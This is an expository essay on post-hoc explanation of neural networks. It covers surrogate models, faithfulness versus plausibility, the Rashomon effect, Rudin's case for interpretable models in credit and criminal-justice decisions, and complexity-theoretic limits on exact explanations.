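# Simple explanations of deep networks and the limits of post-hoc explanation

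## What it means to explain a trained network by a simpler model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs may represent the pixels of a scan or the details of a loan application, and the outputs the probability of a tumour or a credit score. A computer builds the function by starting from a random one and adjusting it to fit a large set of examples. The result can predict very well without anyone knowing how it does so. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, try to find out. Very often they offer a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, as an explanation of the network.

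A network's units form an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers in between. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) explains that people usually call a network with more than one hidden layer "deep". A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum, typically after replacing negative sums with zero. The value it passes on is its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

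An invented lender will serve as an example. Its network has three input variables: the applicant's late payments in the past two years (L), the percentage of income that goes on debt (D), and age (A). There are two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output:

h₁ = max(0, L − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 0.1 × D − 3)
score = 2 − h₁ − h₂

The lender grants the loan if the score is above zero. For a 24-year-old woman who has three late payments and spends 40% of her income on debt, the activations are 2 and 1 and the score is −1, so the lender turns her down. Age has a weight of zero in both hidden units, so it doesn't affect anyone's score. The network has eleven numbers, including those two zeros, and a reader can check them all by hand.

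Engineers choose a network's layout, its training data and the training procedure, but training sets its numerical weights. In supervised training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrower repaid. It measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

A modern language model has billions of weights. Its developers can print out any weight and record any activation, but they learn surprisingly little from doing so. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. Amodei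 borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

More access to a network would not by itself explain it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how training produced that function. Designers can have full access to the training process and still face learning opacity. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of credit scoring. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer has a right to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how,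 and merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the case, adds that the court considers even a detailed step-by-step description of the procedure insufficient.

### Nature's box and the network's box

Statisticians had argued about opaque models well before deep networks became common. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that connects input variables x to responses y. He saw two cultures with different ways of dealing with the box.

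Members of the larger culture, which he put at 98% of statisticians, assume a form for what happens inside. A standard choice is the linear equation

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M + ε

where ε is random noise. They estimate the coefficients b from data and read them as facts about the process. This is a data model. Its attraction is a simple picture of which variables matter and by how much, and its danger is that the picture belongs to the equation. Breiman recalls a study of faculty salaries that regressed pay on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Few people in those years asked whether a linear equation could have generated such data in the first place. Conclusions from a fitted model, in Breiman's words, "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's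 mechanism."

The other 2% leave the inside of the box unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on data not used to fit it. Breiman had built such an algorithmic model as a consultant to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to determine from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He had 30,000 compounds, set aside 5,000 for testing, and built a decision tree from a pool of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum. The tree was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. It is worth little as a theory of how molecules break apart, but the agency had not asked for one. Breiman distinguishes the cultures by whether they model the inside of the box, and by that criterion neural networks are algorithmic models.

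Breiman admitted that a successful algorithmic model adds a second black box to nature's, one "only slightly less inscrutable". That second box can itself be modelled. Breiman tested how well a model emulates nature by giving both the same case x and comparing how close their outputs are. The same test works when a network takes nature's place and a simpler model takes the network's. Breiman also reports an early example. A computer scientist who managed money with large neural nets told him that his group explained the nets to clients by fitting binary trees to their inputs and outputs and showing the clients the trees, which he said kept them happy.

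Those trees were surrogates, simpler models fitted to a network's outputs and offered as explanations of it. Breiman's criterion applies to them too, with the network in place of nature. The trees reproduced the nets' outputs but did not model their internal workings. Someone who wants to know how the nets got their answers has to model those workings, and is much better placed to do so than someone modelling nature. Anyone with access to the network can run it on any input, repeat the run without noise, and read and overwrite every internal value.

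Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the task has a simple model that predicts accurately, whether this particular network has a simple description, and whether we can learn anything about the world from a description of the network.

A simple model can predict outcomes accurately without describing how a trained network predicts them, and the reverse is also possible. Whether three rules suffice to predict who repays a loan depends on the borrowers, not on any network a lender has trained. (Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity; *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) disputes this.) Even if three rules do suffice, the lender may own a network of a million weights that reaches the same accuracy in a way nobody can summarise. In the journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines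 the reverse case, an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange things are basketballs. It might label everything orange as a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures. That one rule would describe the network completely, but it would not be a reliable way to recognise basketballs in general.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) write the relation between a phenomenon f, a trained network h* and an explanation g* as a chain, f ← h* ← g*. Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Reliability is how well the network's predictions match the phenomenon, and faithfulness is how well the explanation approximates the network. Neither shows whether the network works the way the phenomenon does, so claims about the structure of the world need evidence from outside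 the chain. Nearly everything people call an explanation of a network concerns the link from g* to h*.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished two possible meanings, transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from a trained model, with or without learning how it works.

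Transparency has three forms. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The eleven-number loan network easily meets this standard, but a linear model with a million terms does not, because at one multiplication a second the calculation would take more than eleven days of continuous work. Lipton concludes that no type of model, whether linear model, rule list or decision tree, is inherently interpretable, because a large enough model of any type is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

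A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Linear models don't always meet this standard, despite their reputation for it, because a weight that seems to give the strength of one factor can depend on which other inputs are included. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable.

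Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data, whereas there was no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Linear models are therefore clearly more transparent in this sense. But to match a deep network's accuracy, they often need elaborate hand-built inputs, which make them lose decomposability. The common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not therefore means little unless it specifies which sense of "interpretable" is meant.

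A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. Lipton's examples include a sentence of text, a picture of what a unit responds to, and a list of similar past cases. The great practical advantage is that the model loses no accuracy. The weakness is that the explanation may not reflect how the model made its decision. Lipton sees the same problem in people, who may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. College admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" or "originality" to explain choices when, according to journalists and social scientists, those reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

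Post-hoc explanations can be global or local. A global explanation is a simplified model meant to hold for every possible input. A local explanation covers a few inputs, typically just one, such as a single applicant's refusal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares both to scientists' rough models of physical systems, which are useful as long as the user knows where they stop working. It criticizes explainable AI for generally neither testing its approximations properly nor identifying where they hold. The risk is obvious with local explanations, since an explanation of one refusal may not apply to the next.

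### A convincing explanation that is false

Suppose the lender has forgotten how its network works and hires consultants to build a surrogate. They produce a single global rule: the network refuses applicants under 30. Of 1,000 past applicants, 300 were under 30. The network refused 280 of these and 30 of the other 700, so the rule agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000. This share, 95%, is the rule's fidelity. The rule is also plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, because most people would expect a lender to be wary of young applicants.

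The rule is still false, because age has no influence on the score. Younger applicants in this lender's records had more late payments, and the rule reflects that correlation. A 24-year-old woman who believes it will wait until she is 30 instead of paying her bills on time.

Her mistake concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and warns that an explanation that is only plausible may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. The rule would give the wrong reason even if the lender had refused everyone under 30 and nobody else, which would make its fidelity 100%. It would also fail once a 24-year-old with a clean record applied, because fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs.

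Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, believes that a simpler model was mistaken for an explanation of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use widely in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its variables, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the data sets she has worked with, and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race could receive a weight in the journalists' model even if COMPAS does not use it. She does not prove that race plays no part, but argues that the journalists could not tell from their model whether it does. She proposes calling such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

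Rudin goes further and argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since one that was right everywhere would equal the original and make it unnecessary. This doesn't seem to follow, because a network may be far larger than the function it computes. A network with ten thousand weights could give exactly the same scores as the eleven numbers above, and those numbers would then be correct for every applicant and still much easier to read.

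We can catch the lender's false rule with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value of the network, made to see how the output responds. If we change the woman's age from 24 to 44 and leave the rest alone, her score stays at −1. If we instead change her late payments from three to one, the score rises to 1 and she gets the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union had a similar idea when it suggested telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. We learn more about the mechanism by changing internal values. If we force h₁ to zero, the woman gets her loan, but if we force h₂ to zero, the score only reaches 0 and she is still refused. So late payments alone were enough for a refusal, and debt alone was not. Researchers also intervene on large models. Amodei describes how Anthropic amplified an internal feature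 that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, after which the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

Anyone can check an explanation of the toy network against the eleven numbers. No such check is available for a network with billions of weights, and a researcher can try only some of the possible interventions on some of the possible inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes all measures of faithfulness as proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

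## Whether the task itself admits a simple and accurate model

If three rules predicted loan defaults as well as a deep network does, the lender could use the rules and would have no network to explain. Leo Breiman thought such cases were rare. Much of his evidence came from decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Breiman, who co-invented CART, the classic algorithm for building trees, gave them an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His random forests predicted better by having 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, vote on every case. He compared forests with single trees on ten data sets. Forests cut the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, for example, and from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising letters. But hardly anyone can follow a vote among 100 trees, so he gave forests an F for interpretability. Breiman called this conflict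 between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

In the same paper, Breiman observed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film whose witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Suppose a statistician wants the best linear equation that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, though they differ on which variables matter. Breiman saw the same effect in neural networks when he trained a small network 100 times on simple data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

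Breiman used the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, to argue against data models. Two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, pass all the standard tests and come to different conclusions about nature, and they can't tell from the data who is right. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin uses the same effect against Breiman's Occam dilemma, his claim that accurate models generally have to be complex. If a data set has many good models, she argues, some of them are likely to be simple, so a large Rashomon effect and an Occam dilemma don't generally occur together.

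### From many good models to a simple one

The argument begins with a definition from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to ten levels. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

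where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong about 28% of past loans and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 29%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class F that belongs to this set.

A random-sampling example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the class. The chance that none of k simple models is good is then roughly 0.99 to the power k, or about half a percent for 526 simple models. If only 0.1% of the class were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random, but offer it as a rough picture of simple models that are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones.

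Their more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also assumes that the error is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's outputs can change its error only a little, so models close to a good one tend to be good too. By the first assumption, a ball of radius δ around a good complex model contains a simple model, and if the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, that simple model is also good. A larger Rashomon set has room for more non-overlapping balls, each containing a different simple model.

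The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. The three list several approximation results in its support, including one for piecewise-constant functions, the family to which decision trees belong. With d input variables and N pieces, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many with ten variables, so the result gives little assurance that a tree with seven leaves will be accurate. A small tree may still come close enough on a particular data set, but that would be because of the data rather than a general theorem.

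Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest an indirect test, which is to run several very different algorithms on the data and see whether they do about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends this test as a rule of thumb. Similar scores correlate with a large Rashomon set but don't prove that one exists.

### How noise favours simple models

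In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of so many data sets to randomness in the outcomes. Whether a borrower defaults, for example, depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and noise then flips each recorded outcome with a probability of 20%. The model will appear wrong in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The variance of its error is e(1 − e) for an error rate e, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

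Second, the more variable the errors, the less the training data reveal about performance on new cases. Take all the models whose error on the whole population is close to the best possible, and let |R| be their number and σ² the largest variance among them. With n training cases, and with probability at least 1 − ε, the error of each of these models on new cases exceeds its training error by at most

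(2/3n) × log(|R|/ε) + √( (2σ²/n) × log(|R|/ε) )

The second term grows with the noise.

Third, an analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and move to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process on four real data sets. As they added more noise, cross-validation (testing a model on parts of the data left out of its training) picked shallower CART trees.

Fourth, a simpler class has a larger share of good models. The team proved this for decision trees under assumptions they consider realistic, and on 14 data sets they found that the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees. The analyst now has a class in which good models are common, and may be able to find an even simpler model among them.

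The fourth step only compares simple models with the best simple model. The evidence that simple models perform about as well as complex ones comes from the held-out tests in the third step. Those tests depend on the amount of data, because n appears in the denominator of both terms. With a hundred times as many cases, the second term shrinks to a tenth and the analyst can use a more complex model. So noise makes a complicated pattern hard to learn from a limited number of cases, but it doesn't make the pattern itself simple. The team acknowledges that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

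### Better simple models than Breiman's

Breiman may also have underrated simple models because he judged them by weak examples. CART builds a tree one question at a time, always choosing the question that looks best at that point, and then prunes the tree by rules of thumb. If loans fail when exactly one of two conditions holds, for example, neither condition may be informative by itself, so CART can overlook a tree that needs only those two questions. Newer algorithms such as GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) look for the tree that is best as a whole, counting both its errors and its number of leaves. According to Rudin, they find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, which was impossible on a 1984 computer. She accuses Breiman of treating "CART tree" and "decision tree" as the same thing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin,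 Zhong and colleagues, 2024) supports the distinction by citing experiments in which CART rarely found a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different parts of the data.

Rudin counts two other kinds of model as simple. A generalised additive model computes a separate function of each variable and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function can be drawn as a curve and need not be a straight line. In a model of criminal reoffending, for instance, the risk can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't express. A scorecard is simpler still, assigning a few points to each answer, usually in whole numbers, that a clerk can add up. Rudin's informal standard is that a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

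### The evidence from credit and crime

The best-documented comparison uses data that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. Entrants had 23 variables about people's credit histories and had to predict who would default. The organisers wanted post-hoc explanations of black boxes, because they believed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin and colleagues give these results:

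| Model | Accuracy on held-out cases |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees (each new tree corrects earlier ones) | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive model (small additive models, combined by another) | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Sparse additive model with 11 variables | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
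| Single optimised tree with seven leaves | about 72% |

On these data the network's eight layers bought nothing. GOSDT needed 8.1 seconds to find the seven-leaf tree.

The models agree in accuracy but not in their reasons. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much worse each model's predictions became. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the two-layer additive model by only 1%. The additive model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. An applicant can therefore get a perfectly true account of why the additive model refused her, and an equally accurate rival might have refused her for other reasons or not at all. (A single network can raise a similar problem if several explanations fit it equally well.)

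Breiman received similar evidence from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO) and contributed a comment to Breiman's paper. Hoadley had built an additive scorecard with 27 characteristics and 162 weights, which he nicknamed the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, whereas Rudin considers it the norm. Another of Hoadley's results is less favorable to Rudin's view, because the Fat Scorecard also beat the thinner, more traditional scorecard on four test samples spread over three years. A typical Fair, Isaac scorecard had only about 15 characteristics. Some simplification therefore reduced accuracy, even though going from 162 weights to 2,000 did not improve it.

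For criminal reoffending, Rudin and colleagues expect the same pattern, because so much can happen in the months or years between a prediction and its outcome. They cite several studies in which simple models did as well as complex ones, but give no error rates. As their own illustration, they list the 1,365 best sparse trees for ProPublica's COMPAS data. The list is good evidence of a Rashomon effect among small trees, but it doesn't by itself show that small trees match large models. Evidence for that would have to come from the studies they cite.

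### Simple models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argued for using an interpretable model from the start where a mistake can deny someone bail or a loan. Rudin and colleagues later argued that companies tend to give narrow explanations of black-box models because they have an interest in keeping those models secret. These explanations may be unfaithful, like the false rule about applicants under 30, or they may name the right factors but omit how those factors counted and whether others mattered. The applicant can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the reasons from the model itself.

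Using a model people can understand can also improve accuracy. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power company's engineers could understand. Their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions.

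Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default where outcomes are noisy and such models have done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions where a model is always right, where nobody needs a reason for its output, or where an interpretable model is impractical to build. They give models that detect lesions in medical images as an example of the first exception, which seems to overstate how accurate those models are.

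Breiman argued in 2001 that the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information", and that a complex model may provide more of it. He used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression on 19 variables predicted the wrong outcome for 17.4% of the patients, little better than the 20.6% error from assuming that everybody survives. When Breiman used only the two variables that the regression identified as important, the error was 22.9%. A random forest reduced the error to 12.3% and identified two other variables, 12 and 17, which carried nearly the same information as each other.

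This is a good argument for using a black box to learn about the data, but a weaker one for using it to make decisions, because the forest led Breiman to a simple model that was nearly as accurate. Once the forest had identified variable 12, he tried a logistic regression with that variable alone and got an error of 15.7%. This one-variable model did better than the 19-variable one and misclassified only about five more patients than the forest. The 15.7% figure may be slightly too low, since he chose the variable using data from the same patients.

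Another objection is that nobody knows in advance whether a simple model will be good enough, and searching for one can take a lot of computation. Finding the best sparse model is often NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and Rudin and colleagues grant that interpretable models are not easier to design. They propose fitting black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with a modern interpretable method. This seems right, and it lets a lender measure any shortfall in its own case, but it doesn't settle how large a shortfall is acceptable. For a lender with a million applicants, one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 decisions. The FICO results vary by about two points, so they can't rule out a one-point gap, although the averages favour the additive model.

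### Where noise is low

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. In a problem without noise, the input determines the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and natural language processing as problems of this kind and accepts that very complex networks dominate both.

Breiman's comparison of trees and forests fits this division only partly. On handwritten digits, which have little noise when they are legible, the forest cut the error from the single tree's 17.1% to 6.2%. On diabetes data, which are probably much noisier, it cut the error only from 25.3% to 24.2%. But on a set of glass samples, the forest did much better than the single tree even though its error was still high, at 22% compared with 30.4%. A high error rate can have causes other than noise, such as too few examples.

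Language is a harder case for Rudin than she allows. Whether a review is favourable may have a definite answer, but language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, and most sentences can continue in many ways. The outcome is very noisy, yet large networks still outperform simple models by a wide margin. The formula for the generalisation gap suggests that this is because language models train on so much text that they can learn complicated patterns despite the noise. No small tree comes close to capturing those patterns, so a good interpretable language model, if someone builds one, won't be small. Noise is therefore not enough for a simple model to do well. Either the data must also be limited, or a simple model must be able to approximate the pattern.

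Noise also matters when explaining an existing network. A loan network always gives the same score to the same application, so its outputs are labels without noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and fit when someone approximates an existing model, even if the original task had none. The seven-leaf tree and the eight-layer network each classify 72% of applicants correctly, but they could disagree about 56% of applicants if they never made the same mistake.

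### Networks for tables

Most of the noisy problems Rudin has in mind come as tables, with a row for each person and a column for each variable. In July 2025 she wrote that neural networks had made no progress on many such problems, "because they can't". Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a new kind of network, test this claim. They train in advance on very large numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies a table of cases with known outcomes, plus some new cases, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

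*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the developers, states that boosted trees had been the reliable default for decades, but that over the past year tabular foundation models have replaced them as the strongest predictors on small to medium-sized standard benchmarks. The second version of TabPFN, which handled up to 10,000 rows, was the first such model to beat carefully tuned boosted trees. Version 2.5 raised the limit to 100,000 rows.

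If the developers are right, sophisticated methods no longer all perform about the same on tables. Rudin's "can't" also looks too strong. Her theory explains why a flexible model that learns from a few thousand noisy rows will overfit them, which forces the analyst to use a simpler one. TabPFN avoids overfitting differently. It has already learned from the artificial tables what kinds of pattern to expect, and it doesn't fit its weights to the new rows. Noise still limits how accurate any model can be, and no network can beat a scorecard that has reached that limit, but whether a given scorecard has reached it must be tested.

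The narrower claim, that networks gain little over good simple models on noisy data, has not yet been refuted. Standard benchmarks mix noisy tables with clean ones, and a network that beats boosted trees may still not beat the best simple model. On the FICO data, boosted trees did worse than logistic regression and the two-layer additive model. A fair test would compare TabPFN with optimised trees and additive models on the same loan and reoffending records, and check whether any lead it has is larger than the variation between test samples.

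## How short an exact explanation can be, and how hard it is to find

Rudin's argument that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere can fail because a network can be far larger than the function it computes, as when ten thousand weights give the same scores as the lender's eleven numbers. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, avoids this problem by measuring the function instead of the network. Rao uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f(x) for every input x. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. The ten-thousand-weight network and the eleven-number model compute the same function, so they have the same K.

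### The complexity gap theorem

Let f be the network's function and g an explanation that also gives an output for every input. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input x.

If f and g agree on every input, then the shortest program for g, which has length K(g), also computes f. No program shorter than K(f) computes f, so K(g) can't be smaller than K(f).

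(Rao's version includes a small constant margin between the two complexities, which the proof doesn't need.) Nearly all of the result follows from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest exact description, since anything shorter can't be exact. It doesn't depend on any property of neural networks. It also doesn't make Rudin's argument work, because the shortest program may be much shorter than the network's list of weights.

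The theorem also doesn't let anyone show that a particular network has no short explanation. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure finds it for every function. Writing a short program that matches the network everywhere shows that the network's complexity is low, but failing to find such a program doesn't show that none exists.

Rao equates K with the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function, which seems doubtful. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it. The shortest program for a network might be just as unreadable, but a longer one with named intermediate steps might be easy to follow.

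### Why trained networks are not typical functions

Most functions have no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. A function with a yes-or-no output assigns one answer to each, so there are 2^1024 such functions. Each program computes at most one of them, and there are only 2^501 − 1 programs of 500 bits or fewer, so fewer than one function in 10^157 has a description that short. By the same count, more than 99.9% of the functions need at least 1,014 bits, while listing all the answers takes 1,024.

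Trained networks have much shorter descriptions than typical functions on the same inputs. Suppose a lender asks 100 yes-or-no questions. The table of all possible applicants has about 10^30 rows, and a typical function has no description much shorter than that table. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, listing the weights describes the function in about 16 million bits.

Training provides another upper limit. If the run is reproducible, a program can retrain the network from scratch and apply it to any input. It needs only the training code, the data and the seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Therefore

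K(f) ≤ length of code + length of data + length of seed + a constant

The 100 answers and one outcome for each of 10,000 past applicants take about a million bits. A 50-kilobyte training program adds 400,000, bringing the total to less than a tenth of the 16 million bits in the weights. For a language model, the weights are usually the shorter description. Seven billion weights at 8 bits each take 56 billion bits, while a trillion words and word fragments of training text, at two bytes each, take 16 trillion.

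A training recipe can be a short description of the network it produces, so the counting argument gives no reason to think that trained networks lack short descriptions. Whether the recipe also counts as an explanation is a separate question, and it wouldn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her.

### Complex tasks and complete explanations

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) try to show that a system that performs well on a complex task can't have an explanation that is both short and complete. Their inequality links three quantities for an input x and its correct output y.

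The log perplexity is −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the system assigns to y. It is low when the system predicts the correct output with confidence. The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The remaining quantity is the length |e| of a completely faithful explanation e, which is a text from which a fixed interpreter program can calculate the system's output probabilities for x to any desired precision. If each character of the text takes b bits, then

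−log₂ Q(y|x) + b|e| + 2 log₂(b|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, x or y. The same inequality holds for averages over all the inputs and outputs the system deals with.

The proof uses the explanation to compress y. Anyone who has e can calculate the system's probabilities and use them to build a code in which likely outputs get short codewords. The codeword for y has about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term is mostly the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

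It follows that four conditions can't all hold: the environment is complex (C is large on average), the system performs well (log perplexity is low), the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret it. Suzuki and Wang replace the last condition with shortness, because nobody can interpret a text that is too long to read. A person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year and need 14 years to read the 56 billion bits of a small language model. They conclude that for most applications we should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter.

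That may be good advice, but the inequality gives it little support. C(y|x) is the complexity of a single output, and a program can always print an output by quoting it. A 500-word reply has about 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits at 7 bits per character. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the reply, although a global explanation would have to cover a system with 56 billion bits of weights. Presumably no complete explanation of a chatbot fits on a single page, but the inequality doesn't rule one out.

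In practice the bound is weaker still, because log perplexity accounts for much of the complexity. Suppose a system must predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A typical sequence has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible predictor gives every sequence a probability of 2^(−1000), so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and the lower bound on the length of its explanation is about zero. One line is enough to explain this predictor completely, since it treats heads and tails as equally likely on every toss. Suzuki and Wang point out that complexity and log perplexity needn't be close, and they prove it with an environment that always produces the same incompressible string. A perfect system for that environment has a log perplexity of zero, so its explanation must be about as long as the string. Chatbots are more like the coin predictor, because most questions have many good replies.

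Applying the same argument to many outputs at once gives a stronger result. Suppose a language model assigns a probability close to one to the correct birth date of each of a million people. If the dates follow no pattern, each takes about 15 bits to specify, or 15 million bits in total. Log perplexity contributes almost nothing, so a complete explanation must have roughly 15 million bits, or nearly 400,000 words, because it has to contain every fact the model has stored. An account of how the model stores and retrieves dates could leave out the dates and be far shorter.

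### Approximate, local and partial explanations

The complexity gap theorem concerns agreement on every possible input. Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest disagreement between explanation and network on any input, from expected error, the average disagreement over inputs that occur in practice. For yes-or-no decisions, the worst-case error is 1 if the two disagree about even one conceivable applicant. The rule that the lender refuses everyone under 30 has a worst-case error of 1 and an expected error of 5%.

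Rao states that average error, too, must be above zero for any explanation simpler than the model. The claim fails when some inputs never occur. For example, no applicant has a negative age, so if a network behaves in a complicated way only for negative ages, a simpler description that ignores them has an average error of zero.

Even random functions, which are the hardest to explain, allow a gradual trade-off between an explanation's length and its average error. This contradicts another of Rao's theorems, which is that for nearly all random functions with n yes-or-no inputs, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2^n answers gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. A program could store 90% of the table and answer "no" for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of all inputs. The calculation in Rao's proof works only for explanations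 up to about 18% of the table's length.

For smooth functions of d numerical inputs, Rao derives an upper limit on the length of explanation needed for a given worst-case error. The limit grows exponentially with d because Rao again uses a piecewise-constant approximation, which records one output for each small cell of the input space. An upper limit can't show why networks with many inputs are so hard to explain, although Rao uses it that way. The average of a thousand inputs is also a smooth function, and it can be explained in one line. Rao also gives a lower limit for all smooth functions, which can't be right because it would apply even to a constant function. The number of cells depends on where the data lie. If data with 1,000 variables lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is ten instead of 1,000.

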